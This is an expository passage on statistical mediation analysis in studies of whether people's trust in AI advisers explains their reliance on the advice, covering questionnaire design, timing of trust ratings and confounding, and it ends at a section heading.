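A small change in the direct effect can determine whether a result is called full mediation. Fischer, Kim and Hong (2023), in *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance*, showed 239 people a picture and description of a robot called Pepper. They reported that perceived trustworthiness "fully mediated" the effect of the robot's perceived warmth on trust. The total effect was 0.48, the indirect effect 0.40 and the direct effect 0.08. The interval for the direct effect ran from −0.005 to 0.165, so it included zero, but its upper end was about a third of the total effect. When Fischer and colleagues replaced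 the single trustworthiness score with its three components, the direct effect was 0.09 and they reported it as significant.

Calling mediation "full" can also discourage people from looking for other mechanisms. Rucker and colleagues describe an experiment by Tormala and others in which people who had to list ten positive thoughts about an issue ended up with less favourable attitudes than people who had to list two. Confidence in those thoughts seemed to mediate the effect fully, because the direct effect was no longer significant. The researchers still tested a second mediator, the number of negative thoughts that came to mind unasked, and found another significant indirect effect, slightly larger than the first. In research on AI advice, a finding that trust "fully mediates" an effect on reliance would likewise not rule out the possibility that people also judge each recommendation on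 its merits.

Baron and Kenny were more cautious than many who used their steps. They thought most psychological effects have several causes, so researchers should usually hope to find a mediator that reduces the direct path rather than eliminates it. Reporting the direct and indirect effects with their intervals is more informative than labelling the mediation "full" or "partial".

### Why the share mediated is unstable

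The share mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the imagined experiment it is 0.08 / 0.20, or 40%. This share depends heavily on the direct effect, which the experiment measures imprecisely. If a second sample gave the same indirect effect, the share would be 80% with a direct effect of 0.02 and 25% with a direct effect of 0.24. Both of these direct effects are well inside the interval from the first sample.

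The instability gets much worse as the total approaches zero. If the indirect effect is still 0.08 and the direct effect is −0.06, the total is 0.02 and the share is 400%. If the direct effect is −0.10 instead, the total is −0.02 and the share is −400%. A change of 0.04 in one estimate has moved the share by 800 percentage points, and neither figure can be read as a share of the total because both fall outside the range from 0% to 100%.

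The results from Jin and colleagues show a milder form of the problem. Their figures imply that the indirect effect through supported performance made up about 19% of the total effect for students whose agent waited for questions and 76% for those whose agent took the initiative. The indirect effect was smaller in the second group (0.022 against 0.032), and its share was large only because the total effect was close to zero. Neither indirect effect was significant.

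MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the share is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a 2021 review, found that over a third of the studies it covered reported the share, including 21 with fewer than 500 participants. For samples that small, the review recommends giving only the indirect effect and its interval. The indirect effect is also easy to interpret on its own, since a value of 0.08 means 8 more switches for every 100 disagreements.

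### When reliance is a yes-or-no choice

The arithmetic so far measures reliance by each person's switch rate. Many researchers instead analyse single decisions, in which a person either switches or doesn't. They usually use logistic (or "logit") regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 by modelling the log-odds of switching. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching. Probit regression is similar but uses the normal curve.

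On these scales, *c* − *c′* and *ab* no longer have to be equal, because a logistic coefficient can change when another predictor enters the equation, even if that predictor is unrelated to the adviser. Suppose that in a different experiment, half the participants with each adviser trust AI. The adviser has no effect on trust, so there is no indirect effect.

| Participants | Switch rate, 60% adviser | Switch rate, 90% adviser | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
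|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| High trust | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| Everyone | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.24 |

A logistic regression without trust gives *c* = 1.24, and one with trust gives *c′* = 1.39. Subtracting them suggests an indirect effect of −0.15, which comes entirely from the log-odds scale. The difference in probability is 0.30 in every row. Statisticians call a measure with this property collapsible, and *Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that differences in probability are collapsible while odds ratios are not. Rijnhart, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator*, warn that subtracting logistic coefficients can make an indirect effect appear where there is none.

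Subtraction can get the size of a real indirect effect wrong. Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis*, simulated studies of 1,000 people with a true indirect effect of 0.36 on the log-odds scale. When the outcome occurred half the time, multiplying *a* by *b* gave an average of almost exactly 0.36, but subtraction gave about 0.29. Three formulas for the share mediated, which always agree in linear models, gave averages of about 38%, 41% and 33%. In real data on 360 Dutch adults, where the mediator was also yes-or-no, the same formulas gave 25%, 32% and 6%.

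Multiplication is therefore safer, but its result is still in log-odds, and how much a given change in log-odds alters the switch rate depends on the starting rate. An increase of about 0.32 raises a switch rate of 52% to 60%, but a rate of 5% only to about 7%. The rule that *ab* equals the causal indirect effect on this scale also requires the outcome to be rare, at 10% or lower according to the 2019 paper. The imagined experiment doesn't meet this condition, because people switch in 40% to 60% of disagreements.

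A better approach is to predict probabilities from the regressions and subtract those. The researcher predicts each person's chance of switching with the 60% adviser and the trust they would have in it, then with the 90% adviser but the same trust, and finally with the 90% adviser and the trust they would have in that one. The averages correspond to the three rows of the first table. If they are 0.40, 0.52 and 0.60, the direct effect is 0.12 and the indirect effect is 0.08, which add up to 0.20 again. *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2018) gives the formulas for logit and probit models, following work by Imai and colleagues.

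## How and when should people be asked about their trust?

Mediation analysis treats a person's answers to a questionnaire as their trust, so its results depend on what the questionnaire asks and when, and researchers don't agree on either. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) examined the 128 most cited studies in the field. Standardized questionnaires appeared in 74 of them, but the most popular one appeared in only 17. In 35 studies, the researchers wrote their own items. In 88 studies, people rated their trust only once.

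### The main questionnaires

The most popular questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) published in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They started with words that people associated with trust and distrust, grouped them by similarity, and turned the groups into 12 statements. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable", "I can trust the system" and "I am familiar with the system". Many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

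Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, note that the 2000 article never defines trust. They add that participants judged single words during the scale's development, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements.

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire starts from a definition instead, one that combines Lee and See's attitude with Mayer and colleagues' willingness to be vulnerable. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 items, which cover six dimensions:

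- reliability and competence ("The system works reliably")
- understanding and predictability ("The system reacts unpredictably", which counts against trust)
- familiarity ("I already know similar systems")
- the intentions of the developers ("The developers are trustworthy")
- general propensity to trust ("Automated systems generally work well")
- trust itself ("I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system")

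A researcher who wants a mediator shouldn't average all 19 items. People's familiarity with similar systems and their propensity to trust mostly predate the experiment, so a more accurate adviser should hardly change them, and including them makes the effect of accuracy on trust look smaller. The reliability items measure perceived trustworthiness. Only the last two items measure perceived trust, and one of them uses the word "rely".

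Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, also from 2000, has 25 items on five dimensions. In 2017 Chancey and colleagues kept three of the dimensions and matched them to Lee and See's grounds of trust, with perceived reliability as performance, perceived understandability as process, and faith as purpose. Performance items ask whether the system works dependably, and process items ask whether the person understands how it behaves. The original faith items are more demanding. One asks whether people believe the system rather than themselves when they are unsure about a decision, which is very close to asking whether they would switch to its advice.

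The shortest method is a single question. In 1992, Lee and Moray asked operators of a simulated pasteurization plant, "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" According to a survey cited in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), 12.6% of trust surveys use one item. A single question takes seconds to answer, but there are no other answers to offset a careless or idiosyncratic one. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues reviewed only studies that used several items, because averaging reduces random error and several items can cover more of a complex attitude.

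Some researchers also ask about self-confidence and subtract it from trust. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, used this difference as its measure of trust. The difference may predict reliance well, but it is a poor mediator for separating the two paths, because it rises if an accurate adviser lowers people's confidence in themselves, even when their trust in the adviser hasn't changed.

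### Do the questionnaires measure the same attitude?

Researchers use factor analysis to check whether answers to a set of items vary together as they would if one underlying attitude produced them all. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the Jian scale this way with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed badly in the other. When the chatbot failed, for instance, it claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "system" changed to "AI".

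The scale easily detected the difference in performance, which accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores. But a model with a single factor running from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of the three main measures of fit still missed its usual threshold. The two factors correlated at −.70, whereas exact opposites would correlate at −1. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should score trust and distrust separately.

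Combining trust and distrust items in one score matters for mediation because the score can change when trust doesn't. Suppose an update to an adviser lowers all five distrust ratings by one point and leaves the seven trust ratings unchanged. Once the distrust items are reversed, the average of all 12 rises by 5/12, or about 0.42 points. The researcher would report that the update raised trust, even though only the distrust ratings changed.

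It is less certain that trust and distrust are different attitudes. All the trust items are positive statements and all the distrust items are negative ones, and people tend to answer negative statements somewhat differently whatever the topic, so part of the second factor may come from the wording. Participants also watched AI systems only in videos, so the results don't show how the scale performs when people repeatedly take advice and learn whether it was right.

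Another analysis compared the Jian and Chancey scales using data from four flight-simulator experiments, in which 129 students used an alarm system that was mostly but not always right and rated it on both scales. This multilevel analysis separated differences between students from changes in the same student's ratings. It confirmed trust and distrust as separate factors in the Jian scale, and performance, process and purpose in the Chancey scale. Overall scores on the two scales were only weakly related. The Jian trust items predicted all three Chancey dimensions, with small to medium effects, but the distrust items predicted none.

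Some of these experiments gave different results on different trust scales. In one, a heavier workload lowered trust on the Chancey scale but had no detectable effect on the Jian scale. In another, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust than those who did two, but only on the Jian scale. A mediation analysis could therefore find an effect on trust with one questionnaire and none with the other, in the same people. The experiments all came from one laboratory and used a simple alarm, so the two scales might agree more closely for an adviser that gives reasons.

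### When trust items ask about reliance

Path *b* is meant to estimate how much trust influences reliance. If some of the trust items measure whether people would rely on the system, the mediator already includes part of the outcome, and *b* will be too large.

Suppose that among people with the same adviser, an item about trust has a correlation of .20 with reliance. An item about willingness to follow the advice has a correlation of .80 with reliance and .20 with the trust item. If all the variables are standardized, so that each has a standard deviation of 1, the average of the two items has this correlation with reliance:

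(0.20 + 0.80)/2 ÷ √((1 + 1 + 2 × 0.20)/4) = 0.50 ÷ 0.775 = 0.65

In these units *b* equals the correlation, so adding one item has more than tripled *b*, from 0.20 to 0.65, even though the influence of trust on reliance has not changed.

Overlap can also move part of the direct effect into the path through trust. In the imagined experiment, the participant who checks each recommendation gives the 90% adviser a 5 for trust, the same rating she would have given the 60% adviser. If the questionnaire also asks whether she would follow the adviser's advice, she might answer 8 for the 90% adviser, because she knows that its recommendations usually pass her checks, but 5 for the 60% adviser. Her average score would then be 6.5 with the 90% adviser and 5 with the 60% adviser, so the analysis would attribute some of her extra switching to trust.

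Fischer and colleagues, for example, asked 239 people to rate the robot Pepper's trustworthiness, their trust in it and their intention to use it, all in one sitting and on 7-point scales. One of the ten trust items was "I would rely on the robot without hesitation", and one of the three intention items was "I intend to use the robot". Someone who agreed with the first would be unlikely to reject the second unless they had no interest in owning a robot. In the final model, the coefficient from trust to intention was 0.61, larger than the two coefficients reported on the path through ability to trust (0.41 and 0.43).

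That model also fixed the direct effect of first impressions on intention at zero, so it could not have detected one. Participants all saw the same robot, and none of them used it. The survey shows that people who answered some questions favourably tended to answer others favourably too, which is much weaker evidence than a change in a system followed by a change in trust and then in behaviour.

Overlap can enter a questionnaire less visibly, through the way researchers choose its items. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) shortened the Jian scale to three items for studies that measure trust repeatedly. The items cover how confident people are in the AI, how reliable they think it is and whether they can trust it. One of the researchers' four selection criteria was how strongly each item correlated with people's intention to follow the system.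 Across their first two studies, these correlations ranged from .71 to .92 for the chosen items, compared with .29 to .42 for the item about familiarity. This is a sensible way to build a scale that predicts intentions, but for mediation it favours items with a large *b*, even though none of the three mentions following advice.

The short form also gave a larger path *a*. In a later study, McGrath and colleagues told participants about a virtual assistant that had recommended either a good phone plan or a bad one. The good assistant scored 1.60 points higher on the full scale and 2.56 points higher on the short one, though different people answered each. Since the indirect effect is *a* × *b*, switching questionnaires can change it considerably.

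A trust item can use the word "rely" without overlapping with the reliance outcome. The six-item survey in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) includes "I can rely on the AI to behave in consistent ways". This item measures a belief about the system's consistency, and someone could agree with it while rejecting most of the advice. An item such as "I would follow its recommendation" does overlap, because it describes the outcome itself.

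Mayer and colleagues define trust as willingness to be vulnerable, so removing every item about willingness makes a questionnaire a poorer measure of trust in their sense. Notes on Körber's questionnaire, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *trust in automation questionnaire*, suggest rewriting its two trust items to ask about that willingness. This would bring the items closer to Körber's definition, but it could also make them overlap more with reliance. Researchers who define trust as an attitude can avoid this overlap more easily. Under either definition, the overlap is less severe when researchers record actual decisions than when they ask about intentions. Repeating the analysis without the doubtful items shows how much those items affect the results.

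Trust items can overlap with perceived trustworthiness too. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Participants used sliders to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Trust ratings correlated at .93 with trustworthiness ratings and at .87 with accuracy ratings. People either didn't distinguish these ideas or didn't bother to when three similar sliders appeared together. Ratings like these would give an analysis almost no basis for treating perceived trustworthiness and trust as separate variables.

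### When a rating can explain a decision

A mediator must come after the cause and before the effect. A trust rating can therefore mediate the effect of a better adviser only if people give it after they have had a chance to notice the adviser's quality, and only for decisions they make after giving the rating.

| When people rate their trust | Decisions the rating can explain | Main limitation |
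|---|---|---|
| Once, before using the adviser | All of them, but only as an effect of people's starting attitude | Cannot carry the effect of accuracy that people have not yet seen |
| Once, halfway | The second half | Trust may change again before the last cases |
| After each block | The next block | Each rating has only a few decisions to explain |
| After every case | The next case | Asks the most of participants |
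| Only at the end | None | Earlier decisions may have shaped the rating |

A trust rating taken before use is still a good measure of what people bring to the task. In the face-matching study, people rated their trust both before and after working with the algorithm, but the researchers decided in advance to test their hypotheses only with the earlier ratings, because experience of the algorithm had not yet influenced them. For the same reason, these ratings can't mediate the effect of the algorithm's performance. The exception is when researchers tell people the adviser's accuracy at the start. A rating given after people read the figure and before the first case can mediate the effect of that information.

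Asking about trust halfway through the task, as Chancey and colleagues did, gives a well-timed rating for the second half, but it may be out of date by the last few cases. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports trust ratings from before and after each of five drives. Average trust rose slightly during the first four drives and fell slightly between drives. It fell during the fifth drive, when the system failed. A rating from the end of one session may therefore be slightly too high for the start of the next.

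In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people rated their trust after each of 40 cases, giving 39 changes in trust per person. Such ratings can show how people react to a particular success or error. The wording of the question matters because trust in the adviser differs from trust in its latest prediction. Ventura and colleagues asked about the prediction. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in these ratings, but only 0.2% of the variation in a 30-item scale about the system as a whole. Trust in one prediction is a poor guide to how a person will treat the next, so a rating of the adviser is usually the better mediator.

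A researcher could also ask about trust after people see the advice but before they give their final answer, so that the rating comes before the answer it is meant to explain. But people may have made up their minds by then. Someone who has just decided to reject a recommendation will probably rate it low because of that decision.

The problem is clearest when people rate their trust at the end, as in the ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, because the rating then comes after the reliance it is meant to explain. A regression on such data will still produce a value for *b*, and its output won't show that the order is wrong.

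Some researchers let people update their rating whenever they like. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* explains that this helps when a robot behaves erratically and then succeeds, because a rating given in between can be linked to the erratic behaviour. But letting people choose when to answer complicates mediation analysis. Those who notice more errors may rate more often, and a long silence could mean either stable trust or inattention.

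### A schedule for 60 cases

In the imagined experiment, each person judges 60 cases in six blocks of ten, learns the correct answer after each case, and rates the adviser after each block. They also rate the adviser before the first case to record their starting attitude.

| Rating | When | Decisions to pair it with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before case 1 | None as a mediator; use it to adjust for starting attitude |
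| 1 | After case 10 | Cases 11–20 |
| 2 | After case 20 | Cases 21–30 |
| 3 | After case 30 | Cases 31–40 |
| 4 | After case 40 | Cases 41–50 |
| 5 | After case 50 | Cases 51–60 |
| 6 | After case 60 | None; it shows where trust ended up |

This gives five usable pairs per person. The pairs aren't independent, because trust after one block depends partly on trust after the previous one, so analysing them together requires models for repeated ratings.

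Participants make their first ten decisions before giving any rating, so no earlier rating can help explain those decisions. The rating after case 10 also rests on little evidence. An adviser with 60% accuracy will be right in at least eight of ten cases about one time in six, and participants who see such a run may reasonably rate the weaker adviser as highly as the stronger one. Longer blocks would give them more evidence on which to base their ratings.

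Longer blocks would also give more decisions per rating. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone will disagree with the 90% adviser in about 34% of cases, or three or four times per block. With three disagreements, the switch rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three blocks of 20 would double the number of disagreements per block but leave only two usable pairs per person.

If the adviser's accuracy changes during the task, each trust rating must be paired with later decisions made under the same accuracy. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), an automated system's reliability rose or fell by 10 percentage points every 50 trials, and people rated it on a one-item slider every 10 trials. The rating after trial 50 reflects the old reliability, but the next decisions are made under the new one. The first rating that can reflect the change comes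 after trial 60, and it can explain decisions from trial 61 onwards.

### What frequent asking costs

Participants who fill in the 12-item Jian scale after each of six blocks give 72 answers. If they filled it in after each of 60 cases, they would give 720, and few people would do that carefully. A three-item scale after each block requires 18. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) used only five trust items, partly to avoid tiring participants. Tired people may answer at random or choose the same number every time. They may also start accepting advice to finish sooner, in which case the questionnaire would change the behaviour it is meant to explain.

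People may also anchor on their earlier answers. Someone who chose 7 ten cases ago may choose 7 again to appear consistent, or because it is easier than reconsidering. Ratings would then be more stable than trust itself. This could partly explain why trust ratings stayed level in the experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli while people's switching followed the aid's reliability. Anchoring would also make an effect that runs through trust look like a direct effect. Repeated questions could instead make ratings change more than trust does, if participants infer that the researcher expects their trust to change.

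Asking people about their trust may also alter it. Asking whether an adviser is deceptive, for example, might prompt someone to check its advice for the first time. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. McGrath and colleagues warn that a 12-item scale interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence that work.

Few experiments have tested whether asking people about their trust changes how they use AI advice. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) had 149 people classify patterns of geometric shapes with an AI's recommendations. Some answered a short or long trust questionnaire before the first block of cases, and others did so before the second. The researchers compared these two groups during the first block, when only one had answered the questionnaire, and found no effect on how often participants agreed with the AI or how long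 they took. Correlations between trust and dependence were also notably low.

The result is reassuring about asking once. But with 149 people split into two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, so this one could easily have missed a smaller effect. It also didn't test what happens when people answer the same question six or 60 times.

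Researchers can check whether asking about trust changes how people use advice by randomly assigning some participants to see no trust question. In the imagined experiment, these participants would use the 60% or 90% adviser for the same 60 cases. The researcher would then compare the gap in switch rates between the two advisers in this group with the gap among participants who rated their trust. If asking makes people more attentive to errors, the gap could widen even when the average switch rate stays the same.

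## When does an indirect effect show that trust causes reliance?

Because the imagined experiment assigns advisers at random, the two groups are alike on average in every other way. The differences between them in trust (*a*) and in switching (*c*) are therefore effects of the adviser, apart from chance. But trust is not assigned at random. The coefficient *b* comes from comparing people who have the same adviser but rate it differently, for example 8 and 5, and these people may differ in many other ways. If those who give high ratings would have switched more often anyway, *b* is too large, and so is the indirect effect, *a* × *b*.

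An indirect effect therefore shows that trust causes reliance only if there is good reason to believe that *b* is causal. To state exactly what this requires, statisticians define direct and indirect effects without referring to regression.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

Each participant would give the 60% adviser a trust rating of M(0) and the 90% adviser a rating of M(1). She also has a switch rate for each combination of adviser and trust. For example, Y(1, 5) is her switch rate with the 90% adviser if her trust were 5. Statisticians call these potential outcomes because she uses only one adviser, so most of them never happen.

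The total effect on her is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Splitting it requires a quantity in between, Y(1, M(0)), which is her switch rate with the 90% adviser if she trusted it only as much as she would have trusted the 60% one. The two parts are then:

natural indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

natural direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The indirect effect is how much reliance changes when trust changes but the adviser stays the same. The direct effect is how much reliance changes when the adviser changes but trust stays the same. These effects are called "natural" because each person's trust is set to the value it would have had with one of the advisers, rather than to a value the researcher picks for everyone.

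Nobody can ever observe Y(1, M(0)). Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, note that this makes some statisticians uncomfortable, while others think such quantities are essential for science and policy. The definition also assumes that only the level of trust matters, not how it came about, which is debatable for trust in AI. Someone who rates her trust in an adviser as 5 because she has seen it fail may treat its advice differently from someone who gives the same rating because of a news story.

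If trust matters more with one adviser than with the other, there are two natural indirect effects. Suppose again that each point of trust adds 0.02 to the switch rate with the 60% adviser and 0.05 with the 90% adviser:

| | Trust of 5 | Trust of 7 | Effect of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% adviser | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 90% adviser | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Effect of adviser | 0.10 | 0.16 | |

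The definitions above change the adviser first and then trust, which gives direct and indirect effects of 0.10 each. Changing trust first gives an indirect effect of 0.04 and a direct effect of 0.16. Researchers should report the results for both orders.

To estimate them, a researcher adds a condition × trust term to the equation for the switch rate. *c′* then becomes the effect of the adviser on people whose trust is zero, which here would be −0.05. Reading it as the direct effect would give the wrong sign, because the better adviser raises switching by at least 0.10 at every level of trust in the table.

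### What the analysis has to assume

Imai and colleagues proved that data can reveal the natural effects under an assumption they call sequential ignorability. In the formulas below, T is the adviser a person gets, X stands for characteristics measured before the experiment, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same". The assumption has two parts:

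- **The adviser is ignorable.** Which adviser a person gets is unrelated to the trust and switch rates she would have with either one: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X.
- **Trust is ignorable.** Among people with the same adviser and the same measured characteristics, a person's trust is unrelated to how often she would switch at any given level of trust: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X.

Random assignment guarantees that the adviser is ignorable, but not that trust is. If both are ignorable and the linear equations are correct, *a* × *b* is the natural indirect effect. The usual regressions are therefore a reasonable way to calculate the effect, but treating trust as if it were random is doubtful.

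Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, call the assumption about the mediator "particularly strong", because there could always be another unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome. No test on the data can show that trust is ignorable, however large the sample.

Measuring trust before reliance isn't enough either. In their study of AI-supported writing, Jin and colleagues measured students' performance with the AI before their performance without it. They point out that this order supports a causal interpretation but does not establish it, because something unmeasured could have influenced both performances. Something unmeasured could likewise influence both a trust rating and the decisions that follow it.

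### Common causes of trust and reliance

A confounder here is anything that influences both trust and reliance, and not just one through the other. General readiness to trust AI is an obvious candidate, because someone who has it may rate the adviser highly and also accept advice out of habit.

In the survey of financial advice by Kapadia and colleagues, people with more general trust in AI reported more trust in the advice (a standardized coefficient of .202) and more intended reliance on it (.227). When the model also included people's judgements of the advice and their trust in it, the coefficient for intended reliance fell to .053, which was still statistically significant. Most of the association between general trust and intended reliance could therefore be mediated by what people thought of the advice, but a small part may not be.

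Doubt about one's own ability could have a similar effect. A participant who thinks she is bad at the task may be easily impressed by the adviser, but she would probably switch to its advice often whatever she thought of the adviser.

The difficulty of the cases can bias *b* in the opposite direction. Suppose each participant gets a different random selection of cases, and the adviser makes more mistakes on hard ones. Participants with harder selections will trust the adviser less but also need more help, so they may switch more. This would make *b* too small and lead the analysis to understate the path through trust. Researchers can remove this confounder by giving everyone the same cases. They can also measure readiness to trust and self-confidence before the first case and add them to both regressions, but this works only for characteristics they have thought of and measured well.

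To see how large the bias can be, suppose each point of trust really adds only 0.01 to the switch rate. A person whose readiness to trust is one standard deviation above average rates the adviser 1.2 points higher, and at any given level of trust she switches 0.10 more often. Trust ratings among people with the same adviser have a standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 4. A regression that leaves out readiness will then give:

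*b* = 0.01 + (1.2 × 0.10)/4 = 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04

| | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Indirect effect (2 × *b*) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Direct effect | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Total effect | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The estimate of the total effect is correct because it depends only on random assignment. But the researcher would report that trust mediates 40% of the effect when the true figure is 10%.

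A bootstrap interval can't reveal this, and with more participants it would narrow around 0.08. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-generated explanations, follows common practice and counts its mediation hypothesis as supported if the bootstrap interval lies above zero. It also repeats the analysis using only the 75 of 128 participants who passed every attention and honesty check. These are sensible precautions against chance and careless answers, but they don't rule out a common cause.

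The confounder in this example is strong, accounting for 36% of the variation in trust among people with the same adviser. The coefficient of .202 in Kapadia and colleagues' survey corresponds to about 4%. A confounder with the survey's coefficients would inflate *b* in the imagined experiment by at most about 0.005. General trust in AI is therefore unlikely to produce a bias of 0.03 by itself, although several confounders together might.

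### When the system causes the confounder

The errors a participant sees are harder to deal with than her readiness to trust, because they depend on which adviser she has. In ten cases, the 60% adviser makes four errors on average and the 90% adviser makes one. This difference is probably the main reason people trust the better adviser more. The number of errors also varies by chance. About 35% of people with the 90% adviser will see none, and 26% will see two or more.

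Errors may also change reliance through a route other than trust, for example when a participant learns to check the adviser on unusual cases. The errors would then be a common cause of trust and reliance.

There is good evidence that errors affect both trust and reliance. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to under-rely on it later. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people judged a human adviser who worked with AI oversight. Whether the adviser made errors accounted for 12% of the variation in general trust and 15% of the variation in how likely people said they were to use the adviser again. However, neither finding shows that errors are a confounder, because both could occur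 if errors affected reliance only through trust.

If the researcher ignores the errors, *b* mixes their influence with that of trust, and recording the errors and adjusting for them does not in general solve the problem. Comparing only people who saw the same number of errors removes most of the reason the better adviser earns more trust, and so most of the indirect effect she wants to measure.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when data can reveal the effect along a particular path. Their result implies that when the treatment changes a confounder of the mediator and the outcome, no amount of data can reveal the natural effects without further assumptions, even if researchers record that confounder perfectly. This is because Y(1, M(0)) combines the 90% adviser with the trust a person would have had in the 60% one. Her trust has to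 reflect the errors she would have seen with the 60% adviser, but her checking habits have to reflect those she would have seen with the 90% adviser. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that statisticians call such a confounder a "recanting witness", because it has to take one value on one path and a different value on the other.

A simplified example shows which information is missing. Suppose the researcher records whether each participant noticed an error, and 75% of participants notice one with the 60% adviser, compared with 25% with the 90% adviser. With either adviser, average trust is 4 among participants who noticed an error and 8 among those who did not. Average trust is therefore 5 for the 60% adviser and 7 for the 90% adviser, as before.

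With the 90% adviser, people who noticed an error check everything and have a switch rate of 0.30 regardless of their trust. Among people who noticed no errors, the switch rate rises by 0.10 per point of trust, from 0.30 at a trust of 4 to 0.70 at a trust of 8. The average switch rate with the 90% adviser is therefore 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.60, which is also the same as before.

To work out the average of Y(1, M(0)), the researcher needs to know how many people would notice errors with both advisers, with only one of them, or with neither. Nobody uses both advisers, so the data don't show this. Populations A and B both fit everything she recorded:

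| Would notice an error with | Y(1, M(0)) | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advisers | 0.30 | 25% | 0% |
| Only the 60% adviser | 0.30 | 50% | 75% |
| Only the 90% adviser | 0.30 | 0% | 25% |
| Neither adviser | 0.70 | 25% | 0% |
| **Average of Y(1, M(0))** | | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The average switch rate is 0.40 with the 60% adviser and 0.60 with the 90% adviser. In population A, the indirect effect is therefore 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the direct effect is zero. In population B, the indirect effect is 0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10.

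According to *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022), we can learn the natural effects from data if we further assume that the treatment changes the confounder in only one direction. Here, that would mean that anyone who notices an error with the 90% adviser would also have noticed one with the 60% adviser, which is true of population A but not of B. An experimenter could make this more plausible by having the 90% adviser make only mistakes that the 60% adviser also makes, though people might still overlook some of them.

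Another possible assumption, which Imai and colleagues attribute to Robins, is that the adviser's direct effect on reliance is the same at every level of trust. They say this can fail in many applications. It would fail here if people stop basing their reliance on trust once they notice an error, because fewer people would notice one with the better adviser, and so more people's reliance would still depend on trust.

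Some statisticians estimate a different kind of effect instead. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses interventional effects, which replace the trust a person would have had in the 60% adviser with a rating drawn at random from the group that used that adviser. Researchers can estimate these effects from data despite the confounder. In the example, the interventional indirect effect is 0.15, because two points of trust add 0.20 to the switch rate of the 75% who noticed no error.

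However, *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) proves that with this kind of confounder, interventional indirect effects don't meet the criteria for a measure of mediation. Such an effect could be nonzero even if the adviser didn't change anyone's reliance by changing their trust. The paper also gives the counterargument that this would be extremely unusual, because it could happen only if the people whose trust responds to the adviser were entirely different from the people whose reliance responds to trust.

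A system can cause confounders other than errors. For example, a more accurate adviser may lower people's confidence in themselves. Yin and Hong (2019), in *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, describe the same problem at the online marketplace Etsy, where one change to the site can alter what shoppers do on hundreds of pages. They show that two regressions can still estimate redefined direct and indirect effects if all the relationships are linear, including those with unmeasured variables. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) deals with confounders of this kind that researchers can't observe. This matters for AI advice because a researcher can count the errors an adviser made but not the ones a participant noticed.

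### How strong would a confounder have to be?

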